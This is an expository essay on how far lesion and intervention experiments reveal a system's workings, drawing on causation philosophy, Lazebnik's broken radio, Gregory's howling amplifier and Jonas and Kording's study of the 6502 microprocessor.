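# What breaking and repairing a system can and cannot show about how it works

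## From the effect of an intervention to the function of a part

Scientists who want to know how an unfamiliar system works often damage it on purpose. A physiologist destroys a patch of an animal's brain, a geneticist deletes a gene from a mouse, and a computer scientist switches off part of a trained neural network. Each then looks at what the system can no longer do and infers what the missing part was for. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. An ablation is an intervention that disables the part. Neuroscientists call it a lesion, and geneticists call it a knockout. These experiments are part of reverse engineering, which means working out a system's organisation (how its parts are arranged and interact) from the finished system, without its design documents.

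Removing a part can show that a system needs it without showing what the part is for. Pulling the main fuse of a house puts out every lamp, which shows that changing the fuse changes the lighting. It also supports the claim that the fuse is necessary, because the lamps cannot burn without it with the wiring as it stands. It does not support the claim that the fuse is sufficient, since nothing done to a fuse will light a lamp whose switch is off. Investigators usually want to know the fuse's function, meaning its contribution to the working of the whole, and the experiment is misleading about that. A fuse's function is to melt and cut off the current when it becomes dangerous, but someone who pulled the fuses from a hundred houses with no electrical faults might well conclude nearly the opposite, that fuses produce light.

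### Causes as handles

Even the modest claim that changing one thing changes another takes some care to establish. According to the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes this account and its rivals. The change doesn't have to be possible in practice. On this account, the moon's gravity causes the tides even though no one can move the moon, because physicists can use Newtonian theory to work out what the tides would do if it moved.

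Most of the difficulty is in specifying what counts as "in the right way". A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but forcing the needle down does not cause one. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the needle to match, low readings will still precede storms, but this won't show whether one causes the other. Similarly, patients given a useless drug may recover because being treated helps them. Woodward excludes such cases with four conditions. The intervention must control X completely, overriding its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as being treated did. It must not result from something that affects Y separately, as the setting of the needle did. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, apart from those through which X acts. A lesion that also cuts the blood supply to adjacent tissue fails the second condition, so any ability the animal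 loses may have little to do with the part the surgeon meant to remove.

Interventions this clean are easiest in modular systems, whose parts can be changed one at a time without altering how the others work. The computer scientist Judea Pearl builds modularity into his mathematics. He writes one equation for each causal mechanism, and an intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. Real systems may not behave like that. Nancy Cartwright, a critic of Woodward's approach, gave a 2001 paper on modularity the subtitle "It Can—and Generally Does—Fail".

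Even a perfectly clean intervention on a part that matters can show no effect. Suppose each unit of X directly raises Y by two units and also raises Z by one, while each unit of Z lowers Y by two. The two effects on Y cancel, so changing X alone never changes Y. Woodward would say that X is not a total cause of Y but is a direct cause, because changing X while holding Z fixed does change Y. To discover this, an experimenter would have to intervene on X and Z at once, and would need a reason to suspect Z.

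### Which parts belong to the mechanism

A cause of a behaviour need not be part of the mechanism that produces it. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when tapped on the head, but the tap is not part of the worm. Some of the worm's own cells contribute to the reversal, and others do not. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the component. A touch-sensitive neuron meets both conditions, because the worm fails to reverse when the neuron is silenced, and the neuron fires when the worm is made to reverse.

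Critics objected that the second half of the test makes no sense on Woodward's terms. The neuron's firing is part of the reversal, and a whole cannot cause its own parts. A clean intervention on the whole is also impossible, because no one can change the whole while leaving all its parts alone. In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Povich answered in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* by redescribing what experimenters do. Experimenters intervene on the starting conditions (the tap), on the component, or on both, and they measure the component and the final outcome. In the repaired test, inhibiting the neuron must disrupt the reversal, which tests necessity, and stimulating the neuron must produce the reversal, which tests whether the neuron can drive it. The tap must activate the neuron on the way to the reversal, and the activity must match across the experiments. If a tap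 produces an oscillating burst of firing, but the experimenter made the worm turn with a steady train of 80 pulses a second, the two results concern different activities and cannot be combined into one finding.

The philosophical argument continues. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the repair works as promised, and Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that it turns the relation of part to whole into ordinary causal mediation, in which one cause acts through another. The limits that Craver and colleagues themselves concede matter more to experimenters. They say that passing the test is enough to show that a part belongs, but they do not claim that every part will pass. If a person loses one of two kidneys, the other compensates, so the concentration of the blood plasma stays normal unless something strains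 the system. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, the housing in which the pedal spindle turns, fails the test in a different way. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle, but no one can drive the bicycle forward by stimulating the bracket. Even when a part passes, the test shows only that it lies on the path from tap to reversal, not what it does there.

### Decomposition as a bet

To move from knowing that a part is involved in a behaviour to knowing what it does, investigators usually divide the behaviour into tasks and look for a part that performs each one. In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson (1993) call the first step decomposition and the second localisation. They regard both as heuristics, rules of thumb that are useful but rest on a sometimes false assumption about how far nature divides into units. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* quotes their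 explanation of this assumption, which is that each component of a decomposable system operates mainly by its own internal principles.

The heuristics can be fruitful even when the first guess is wrong. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, describes a common sequence. Researchers first credit a whole ability to a single component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he assigned articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. When new evidence shows the shortcomings of this account, they divide the work among several components. Later, they often find feedback among those components and end with what Bechtel calls an integrated system, whose parts do different jobs while constantly influencing one another. He thinks this weak modularity is enough for mechanistic explanation. Silberstein and Chemero, however, argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory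 strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains explanations in which decomposition and localisation both fail.

A decomposition can also go wrong because the investigator drew up the wrong list of tasks. In 1995 Timothy van Gelder, an advocate of the rival dynamical approach to cognition, offered the speed control of a steam engine as a system that does not divide into components with separate tasks. James Watt's governor keeps the engine at a steady speed. The flywheel turns a spindle with hinged arms, which swing outwards as the spindle spins faster, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. A programmer given the same job might write separate steps to measure the speed, compare it with a target and adjust the valve, but no part of Watt's device does the comparing. Bechtel replies that the device still has parts with distinct functions. The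 arms convert speed into a position that the linkage can use. Holding the arms down makes the engine race, but "preventing racing" is a poor description of what they do. A better description comes from looking at the device rather than from a list of tasks drawn up beforehand.

### Two parts that can do the same job

When several parts of a system can do the same job, losing one changes little. This redundancy can hide what each part contributes. Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and succeeds, scoring 1, if at least one of them works, and scores 0 otherwise. Removing either part alone leaves the score at 1, so an experimenter who ablates one part at a time will assign each a contribution of zero, even though the system fails when both are removed.

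Keinan, Kaufman and colleagues (2004), in *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis*, started from the premise that localising function in a network requires lesioning several elements together. To divide the credit among the elements, they and others used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The method starts with every part missing, adds the parts back one by one, and records how much each raises the score when it is added. A part's Shapley value is the average of these increases over every possible order. If either of two parts alone can raise the score from 0 to 1, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each averages one half. Shapley values always sum to the score of the intact system when the score with every part missing is zero. Here they sum to 1, whereas the effects found by ablating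 each part singly are both zero.

One half is a better answer than zero, but it doesn't show whether the parts are redundant. In a system that needs both A and B, the part that arrives first adds nothing and the part that arrives second adds 1, so each again averages one half, although the system has no redundancy. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) separates the two cases by taking the contribution of the pair as a unit and subtracting the contribution that each part makes when the other is missing. For "A or B" this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, a sign of overlap. For "A and B" it gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, a sign that the parts work only in combination.

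Now suppose that B is silent until A fails, and starts up only then.

| | A or B, both running | B silent until A fails | A and B both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Without A | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Without B | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Without either | fails | fails | fails |
| Loss from ablating A alone, B alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value of A, of B | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
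| Interaction | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| B active in the intact system | yes | no | yes |

The first two columns agree on every single and double ablation, and therefore on any quantity computed from those ablations. They differ only in the last row, which comes from observing the intact system. In the silent case, A normally does all the work, so B's half share reflects something B does only after the experimenter has broken A. Whether that counts as B's function depends on whether one is asking how the system normally runs or how it survives damage.

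Geneticists encounter this arrangement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they handle it. They hold the backup gene inactive and vary the main gene, and the trait changes. Then they disable the main gene and vary the backup, and the trait changes again. Because the backup is normally inactive, the first experiment also shows what the main gene contributes in an undamaged organism. If both genes were normally active, holding the second in its normal state would mean leaving it on, and varying the first would change nothing. The timing of a test can also help. If B takes an hour to start, A will look indispensable in a test during the first few minutes and idle in a test the next day. Biologists call it compensation when the remaining parts change in a way that makes up for a loss.

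Degeneracy, in which structurally different arrangements can produce the same behaviour, is a related obstacle. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained small neural networks (programs built from simple numerical units) to read handwritten digits, and every version was right more than 90% of the time. In networks of 200 units trained with a penalty on large connection strengths, removing the 40 most important units reduced accuracy to chance. In networks trained without the penalty, the same removal left accuracy at 50%, because the work was spread more widely across the units. An observer could not tell the two kinds of network apart from their accuracy before the removals, and a map of the important units in one would be a poor guide to the other.

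### Choosing before knowing

In the example with A and B, the parts were already labelled. In an unknown system, the experimenter has to decide what counts as a part, which behaviour to study and how to score it before knowing which choices suit the system's organisation.

The apparent importance of a part can depend heavily on how the system is divided, as Fakhar and Hilgetag's experiments on a small network show. The network had 19 neurons and played the arcade game Space Invaders badly but well above chance, with an average score of 337 against 148 for random play. When they silenced one neuron at a time, neuron 0 appeared to contribute almost nothing. When they cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 back to itself, even though removing the neuron also removes that connection. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". One of the inputs raises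 its activity, and the loop lowers it. Cutting only the loop makes "no action" win the competition among the outputs, so the player sits still and gets shot. Removing the whole neuron eliminates that option, and play continues much as before.

The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first and traced its importance to the loop. This required many combined lesions. Because 19 parts allow 524,288 combinations of present and absent, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings instead. They warn that the Shapley value measures how much an element contributes, not what it computes. They learned what the neurons compute by recording their activity and following the competition between them. The ranking itself is also open to doubt because the average gives weight to heavily damaged networks that never occur in normal play.

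As a second measure, they recorded how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations among the neurons' activities. The results agreed with the ranking from single lesions but showed no relation to the Shapley ranking. They point out that this agreement gave false confidence in single lesions, the less informative method.

The choice of behaviour can be just as misleading. Craver and colleagues hold that there are mechanisms for particular things a worm does, but no mechanism of the worm as a whole. A part that is idle during one behaviour may be essential to another. An experimenter who picks the wrong behaviour can therefore get clean, repeatable results that suggest a division of labour the system does not have.

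Artificial neural networks suit such experiments because an experimenter can reach every part of them. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable strengths called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error, so no engineer decides what a given unit will do. Most large language models are a type of network called a transformer, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes how relevant other tokens are and mixes in information from them in proportion.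 Other blocks in the layer then process each token's numbers separately. An experimenter can read any activation, set it to zero or another value, and rerun the same input as often as needed, which no one can do with a brain. Like a brain, though, a network can make up for a missing part, an effect known as self-repair. Complete access is also not enough to explain a network's behavior. Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one could write out an entire language model as a single mathematical function and still be unable to explain why it behaves as it does in a particular case.

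## The broken radio

An ordinary transistor radio gives an investigator the same complete access, and engineers already know how it works. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik used one to test the methods of his own field. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers on it a year, yet it seemed to become harder to understand as the facts accumulated. A school mathematics teacher had once advised him to try out a method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken radio that his wife had brought from Russia. The radio had about a hundred components, and the biologists would know at the start only that it should play music.

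The essay is satire, and nobody carried out the experiments. Lazebnik invented the biologists' mistakes, so they aren't evidence of how often real biologists make them (the researchers who later studied a microprocessor as if it were a brain did collect real data). But because we know how a radio works, we can check each step of the biologists' reasoning against it.

### Two aerials and a switch

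The biologists begin by buying many working radios of the same model and sorting the parts by appearance into families, such as square metal objects, round brightly coloured objects with two legs, and round brightly coloured objects with three legs. Because the colours vary, they also repaint some parts and publish papers on the faint distortions this causes. A real resistor often has coloured bands that show its resistance. Painting over them doesn't change the sound, but it hides the value from anyone who can read them. Resistors with the same bands may also serve quite different purposes in different parts of the radio.

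Next they remove parts one at a time, or shoot metal particles at the radios and look for the damage that stopped the music. (Geneticists do something similar when they cause mutations at random and then trace an abnormality to a gene.) One researcher finds that the radio is silent without a certain wire, the only link to a long, extendable object. He names this object the Most Important Component. More experiments show that it should be metal and that longer is better. Then a student in another laboratory shows that the radio can play without it. Her radio needs a graphite object instead, whose length hardly matters, and she names this the Really Important Component. Some radios need the first object, while others that look identical need the second. The dispute lasts until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs, and the switch becomes the Undoubtedly Most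 Important Component.

Lazebnik's descriptions of these parts fit a common kind of portable radio, though he does not say what the parts are. The extendable object is the telescopic aerial, which receives FM. FM signals have a wavelength of about three metres, and a metal rod picks them up well when it is about a quarter of that length, or 75 centimetres. AM signals have wavelengths of hundreds of metres, so a rod of the right length would be too long to carry. Portable radios therefore receive AM with a coil wound on a short dark rod inside the case. The rod looks like graphite but is usually ferrite, a magnetic ceramic that concentrates the wave's magnetic field inside the coil. The switch selects AM or FM.

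This explains the experiments. The metal rod is necessary when the switch is at FM, and a longer rod works better, up to a point. The student is also right that her radio plays without the rod, because her switch is at AM. Both laboratories did their experiments correctly, but they made the mistake of treating "necessary with the switch in this position" as "necessary", and then argued about which part is more important. Calling the switch the most important part repeats the mistake, because the switch receives no signal and only determines which circuits do.

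Collecting more data wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose 60 of 100 radios are set to FM and 40 to AM, and no one has noticed the switch. Removing the telescopic aerials silences 60 radios, removing the ferrite rods silences 40, and removing both silences all 100. The separate effects add up exactly to the combined effect, so the measure of interaction that Fakhar and Hilgetag used would be zero. The aerials would look like two independent parts that supply 60% and 40% of the music, although every radio in the sample depends entirely on one aerial and not at all on the other.

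Part of the explanation also lies outside the radio. The radio has two aerials because broadcasters transmit in two ways, at very different wavelengths. Someone who had never heard of broadcasting could map every connection in the radio and still not know why it needed both aerials.

### Repair without understanding

By the end, the biologists have catalogued every component, described the connections and recorded what happens when they remove each part, alone or in combination. Lazebnik concludes that they can now repair some broken radios. If a part is red in the working radios but black in the broken one, and smells of burnt paint, a new red one will probably make the radio play again, even if no one knows what the part does. He thinks the drug industry is counting on faults of this kind when it asks biologists for a "target", a single malfunctioning molecule responsible for a disease.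 But the repair won't last if a short circuit elsewhere overloaded the original part, because the replacement will burn too.

A mistuned radio is harder, because every part looks healthy and every connection is right. A tuned circuit consists of a coil and a capacitor (a device that stores charge), and it responds most strongly at the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(LC)),

where L and C are the electrical values of the coil and the capacitor. Most transistor radios convert every AM station to one fixed frequency, often 455 kHz, and pass it through several circuits tuned to that frequency. If one capacitor's value is 7% too high, its circuit responds best at about 440 kHz instead. AM stations are only 9 or 10 kHz apart, so this is enough to weaken the sound badly, and with several circuits out of tune there may be no sound at all. Lazebnik compares the biologists' chances of fixing such a radio to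 those of a monkey typing a poem by Burns.

That seems too pessimistic. As long as one station still comes through faintly, a patient person with a screwdriver can turn each adjustable part to where the sound is loudest, repeat the process, and end up with a working radio. This requires only the ability to hear changes in loudness, not any knowledge of tuned circuits, and Lazebnik's biologists already listen for faint distortions.

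Professional repairers also used shortcuts. A lesson from the Radio TV Training School, written for sets with vacuum tubes, advised students to replace certain doubtful resistors even if they tested well. If the resistors were good, students could replace a group of capacitors one by one until they found the faulty one. These are sensible ways to mend a radio, and they work even if the student can't explain the circuit.

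So a single repair attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, is weak evidence of whether the repairer understands the radio. Someone may understand it perfectly well and fail because they have no spare transistor. A repairer also needs to know what the readings should be. Gamma Electronics, a website with advice on troubleshooting radios, recommends comparing measurements with the radio's manual, and warns that a small discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean a fault. The manual is a design document, and someone reverse engineering an unknown system doesn't have one.

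Repair is a better test of understanding when the faults are varied and unfamiliar and there is no working copy to imitate. Prediction is a better test still, because it can distinguish someone who understands tuned circuits from someone who tuned the radio by ear. Only the first can say, before touching the radio, that increasing the capacitance by 7% will move the circuit to 440 kHz. The difference between getting a result and understanding it also matters when researchers edit facts in language models, since an edit may succeed for reasons other than the ones they had in mind.

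### The howl

The psychologist Richard Gregory used a radio to criticise ablation long before Lazebnik did. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, he traces the argument to his first paper, for an early meeting at the National Physical Laboratory on what became artificial intelligence. A radio may start to howl when a part is removed, but that doesn't make the part a howl suppressor. Gregory thought many neurologists made this mistake when a patient who had lost part of the brain developed a new symptom, concluding that the missing part had been preventing it. He argued instead that removing a part leaves a different system, in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed.

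A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by A, and a fraction B of its output leaks back and adds to the input. The output is then A × (input + B × output), which rearranges to

output / input = A / (1 − AB).

If A is 50 and B is 0.01, then AB is 0.5 and the overall gain is 100. The leak has doubled the gain, which only makes the radio more sensitive. If removing a part then raises A to 100, AB becomes 1 and the denominator, 1 − AB, falls to zero. A signal going round the loop now comes back at full strength, so the circuit can sustain it without a station. The amplifier and the leak produce the howl, and both were there before the part was removed.

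The Radio TV Training School lesson describes a fault of this type. When a set oscillates, students should first measure the voltages supplied to the amplifying tubes. If these are too high, the cause is very often a broken resistor in the supply. That resistor helps hold the voltage down, and without it the tubes can amplify too much. The next possible cause in the lesson is a faulty bypass capacitor. Bypass capacitors have a different function, which is to give stray signals a path to ground, so losing one can raise B instead of A. If B rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while A stays at 50, AB again reaches 1, and the listener hears the same symptom as when the resistor breaks.

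Successful repairs are just as ambiguous. Many early sets fed back part of the signal on purpose, because a gain of 500 (AB at 0.9) picks up faint stations that a gain of 50 would miss, but this also made them prone to howling. *Threshold Howls*, a 1929 column in the newspaper *Press*, lists several remedies, including a different resistor at the detector, more current through the detector's filament, a lower voltage on the detector, and a feedback coil with fewer turns or in a new position. An experimenter who tried each in turn could wrongly conclude that the set had several separate howl controls, when it had only one feedback loop.

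Some radio parts do suppress howls, and Gregory's example does not rule this out. Some receivers of the 1920s contained small capacitors that designers had added specifically to cancel the leak, and anyone who removed one and inferred that it had been preventing a howl would have been right. *Causes and Cure of Oscillation*, an article from the same era of radio, remarks that factory-made sets had become so carefully built that uncontrollable oscillation no longer occurred, so manufacturers evidently worked to prevent howls. But removing a cancelling capacitor gives the same result as removing a supply resistor. Measuring A and B separately would help to tell them apart.

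Gregory broadly accepted localisation, the idea that different parts of the brain deal with vision, memory and planning. But he objected to deducing what each part does from the effects of removing it. He thought brain imaging had the same problem, since seeing that an area becomes active does not show how its activity relates to what the whole brain is doing.

### Would a better language help?

Lazebnik is nearly certain that an engineer, or even a trained repairman, could fix his radio, and he attributes their advantage over biologists to language. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with two-way arrows. Engineers draw circuits by fixed rules, so any other engineer can read them, and include the values of the components. They can recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in the diagram of an unfamiliar device and calculate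 what the device will do.

The howling radio supports his argument for using numbers. An arrow diagram of the feedback loop would look the same whether AB was 0.5 or 1, so no one could use it to predict whether the set would play or howl. But the equation alone does not determine what is in the box. A measured gain of 100 fits an amplifier with A at 50 and B at 0.01 as well as one with A at 80 and B at 0.0025. To decide between them, the investigator would have to cut the feedback path and see whether the gain fell to 50 or to 80. The equation is useful for working out which cut is worth making and what the result would mean.

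Lazebnik expects biologists to object that cells are too complex for engineering methods. He replies that a method that does badly on a simple radio is unlikely to do better on something more complex. This is a good argument against removing parts one by one, but it gives little support to engineering methods. He adds that complexity depends on how well people understand a system, and that engineers can design and test a whole aircraft on a computer. But engineers chose the aircraft's parts and could choose ones whose behaviour they knew how to calculate, while nobody chose a cell's parts with that in mind.

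He answers the objection that living things are fundamentally different from machines with the history of urea. Chemists had assumed that only a vital force in organisms could produce substances like urea, until one of them made it from inorganic materials. Gregory (1961), in *The brain as an engineering problem*, had similarly complained that vital forces neither helped anyone understand life nor allowed predictions, and tended to discourage further enquiry. Both are right that appeals to a special essence explain nothing. But a cell could consist entirely of ordinary chemicals and still lack the tidy modules that make a circuit diagram readable. Philosophers have also criticised engineering analogies for reasons unrelated to vital forces.

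His most convincing answer is to the third objection, that biologists know too little about cells to analyse them as engineers would. He asks how they would know what they need to learn without a formal description. Biochemists compared measured reaction rates with calculated ones, and a discrepancy could reveal a missing step and lead to a new enzyme. A vague model can't produce such a discrepancy. The argument requires only that a model make a definite prediction, so it holds even if cells are nothing like radios.

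It is more doubtful that language explains the engineer's success. An engineer who opens an unfamiliar radio knows what radios are for, expects a tuner and an amplifier, and has seen how they are usually built. Symbols for these modules are useful because engineers had already built the modules and agreed on how to draw them. A biologist who learned the notation would have no such background for cells, and would first have to find out whether a cell contained any modules that needed a symbol. In Lazebnik's comparison, the engineer has both the language and the background, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. Lazebnik acknowledges that appeals for a formal biology were already about 60 years old, and that the notations available in 2002 either left out quantities or were too new to judge. The circuit diagram in his essay is of a different radio; the diagram for his own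 was missing, which he says is partly why it was still broken.

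## The microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Lazebnik only imagined his experiments, and he had no diagram of his own radio. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the computer scientist Eric Jonas and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording chose a more complicated device with a complete wiring diagram and actually damaged it. They wanted to find out whether the standard methods of neuroscience lead to a correct account of how something works. Brains can't settle this, because nobody has a correct account of the brain to compare the results with. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circle in which researchers need the right data to judge their analyses and good analyses to judge whether they have the right data. With a processor, they can check a method against ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how the system works.

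The processor was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring between 3,510 transistors. Each of these is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal determines whether current can pass between the other two. The team also inferred 1,018 transistors of another kind, which hold a wire's voltage up until a switch pulls it down. A simulation based on this diagram can run the original games and show the state of every transistor at every moment.

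Jonas and Kording used three games as "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They also tried Asteroids, but only the first three reliably produced a picture. The chip started each game and ran without a player, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play and no one had reconstructed the controls.

### What would count as understanding

Engineering students learn to explain a processor as a hierarchy. At the top, the processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip, the decoder sends signals that connect those registers to the arithmetic unit, and the sum goes back to a register or to memory. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which in turn consist of transistors. Engineers know how each module's outputs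 depend on its inputs. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any analysis would lead them towards this description.

In the preprint of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that, on Lazebnik's view, anyone who can fix something understands it. The published paper drops that sentence, rightly, since a person can replace a burnt part without knowing what it does. Both versions include a stricter test than repair, in which someone understands a region if they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough that a synthetic part could replace it.

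### Breaking one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording used "lesion" to mean forcing a transistor's input high, which kept the transistor on permanently, rather than removing it. After each lesion, they checked whether the chip got far enough to draw the first frame of the game.

A transistor that looks dispensable after one kind of lesion may look essential after another, and the study used only one kind. For example, a NOR gate is a small circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 0. In chips like the 6502, it has two transistor switches side by side, and either one can pull the output down to 0. If one switch sticks on, the output stays at 0 whatever the other input is. If the same switch sticks off, the gate still responds to the other input. In a NAND gate, where the two switches sit one after the other, a switch stuck off freezes the output, while a switch stuck on leaves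 the gate responding to its other input.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44.4% |
| Two | 200 | 5.7% |
| One | 186 | 5.3% |

These counts come from the paper's map of the lesions and its description of methods. They add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one must be slightly wrong. Subtracting the first two counts from 3,510 leaves 385 transistors that affected some games but not others, while adding the last two gives 386. The difference doesn't affect the argument.

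The two large groups are hard to interpret. A transistor whose lesion stops every game may belong to the clock, the decoder or something else that every program uses, so the result doesn't show that it has a role specific to any one game. A transistor whose lesion stops no game may have a backup, or it may already have been on at the moments that mattered. It may also belong to circuitry that the games don't use while starting up, such as the 6502's decimal arithmetic circuits. Or the lesion may have damaged the picture without preventing it, since a first frame in the wrong colours would presumably still count as a success.

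Disabling any one of the 186 transistors in this group stops only one game. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition. Their suggestion that there may be a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor is tongue in cheek. They do not trace what each of the 186 does, but a damaged adder shows how a fault could stop one game and not the others.

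The 6502 adds two eight-digit binary numbers column by column, as people do on paper. Each column has a circuit called a full adder, which takes one digit from each number and a carry from the column to its right, and produces one digit of the sum and a carry for the column to its left. Suppose a stuck transistor makes the carry out of the fourth column from the right always 0. Then 5 + 2 still comes to 7, because nothing needs to be carried out of that column. But 12 + 6, which is 1100 + 0110 in binary, comes to 2 instead of 18, because the missing carry was worth 16. Suppose also that Donkey Kong, while starting up, does a sum like 12 + 6 to work out where in memory to find its next piece of data, and that the other two games do only sums like 5 + 2. Donkey Kong reads the wrong data and crashes, while Pitfall and Space Invaders start normally. The experimenter records the transistor as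 one that only Donkey Kong needs, although its function is to help carry a 1 from one column to the next.

The result also depends on which games the experimenter tried. If a fourth game needed the same carry, the transistor would no longer be unique to Donkey Kong, though nothing in the chip had changed. Trying more games can only shrink the group of transistors for which disabling one stops no game and the group for which it stops every game. The group for which it stops exactly one game could grow or shrink.

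In the preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. By 2017 they had changed this to "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can show, at least for starting this game on this chip. The cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming made a similar point in a blog post that Cocks, a writer on pain, quotes at length. He wrote that the parts carried out simple functions, and that losing them made a particular set of instructions fail catastrophically. This reminded him of a warning from his undergraduate psychology course, essentially Gregory's argument about the howling radio, so neuroscientists already had reason to be careful with lesions.

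Breaking transistors two at a time could reveal backups, but there are 3,510 × 3,509 / 2 = 6,158,295 pairs. Pairs that include one of the 1,560 transistors that stop every game aren't worth testing, because they will almost certainly stop every game too. Two transistors that fully back each other up should both be among the 1,565 with no effect, which leaves 1,223,830 pairs. The simulator runs about 1,000 clock cycles a second, and an Atari needs roughly 20,000 cycles for one frame, so each test would take 20 seconds or more. Testing the remaining pairs would take one computer at least nine months per game, though a large cluster could manage it easily. Testing triples would take far longer, because there are 7.2 billion of them. The results would still be lists of combinations that stop a game, with the same uncertainty about what each transistor does.

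### Wiring, activity and influence

The remaining analyses involved no damage. One used an algorithm that Jonas and Kording had developed for brains, which sorts parts into types by their pattern of connections. In a region of the chip containing three registers, it picked out transistors that hold a stored digit in time with the clock, others that mostly act as inverters (turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1), and others that connect the registers to a shared set of wires. These groups are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a list of groups doesn't explain how the chip executes an instruction. The wiring diagram was also essential for building the simulation, but the simulation only reproduces the chip's behaviour transistor by transistor. Someone who doesn't know about adders and registers would still have to work out how the chip produces that behaviour.

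Next, Jonas and Kording treated each change from off to on as a "spike", the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell. Neuroscientists say a cell is tuned to a feature if its spike rate depends on that feature. For Space Invaders, Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's recent spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A few transistors showed strong tuning. They present five of these, and they know from the chip's design that none of the five is directly related to the brightness of the pixel. They suspect the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game. If the chip draws bright pixels in one stage and does an unrelated calculation at the same time, the transistors for that calculation will look tuned to brightness, because their spike rate and the brightness both depend on the stage.

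Some of the results looked much like brain data. Among 64 transistors in the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders, most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet the number switching on together varied very differently from how it would if the transistors were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in nerve cells, and often hope to use it to learn how the cells interact. Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity over patches of the chip, to imitate the signal that an electrode picks up from many cells at once. The averages contained rhythms that differed from region to region, with a spread of frequencies similar to the brain's rather than the much sharper peaks they had expected. Some neuroscientists take rhythms like these as clues to how brain regions communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation. Since a device made from one kind of switch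 can produce such patterns, finding them in a brain is weak evidence for any particular theory of what the patterns do.

They then used those averages to test for Granger causality between regions. A signal X Granger-causes a signal Y if X's past improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. Despite the name, this doesn't establish causation, because a common cause can also make one signal predict another. The regions were two parts of the decoder, the status bits (which record facts about recent results, such as whether a number was zero), the registers, and the accumulator (the register that receives the results of arithmetic). The resulting map correctly showed influences from the decoder to the status bits and from the registers to the accumulator. But it also showed the two parts of the decoder communicating in Donkey Kong, though they work independently, and it missed the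 accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall.

Whether the second error counts as one may depend partly on what the arrows are supposed to mean. The 6502 copies a number from the accumulator to another register only when the program includes an instruction to do so, so a missing arrow could be accurate for a short stretch of Pitfall but wrong about the chip in general. A neuroscientist who had only the map couldn't tell which arrows were right. In *PLOS Science Wednesday*, a question-and-answer session with readers (Jonas and Kording, 2017), Kording wrote that statisticians who draw these maps know the arrows aren't causal, but that every experimentalist he had discussed them with wanted to read them as causal.

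The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximated the record of their activity, a large table X, as the product of two much smaller tables, W and H. One holds a few underlying signals, and the other holds how strongly each transistor follows each signal. Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals known to be in the chip. One of the six closely followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the line that controls whether the processor reads from memory or writes to it.

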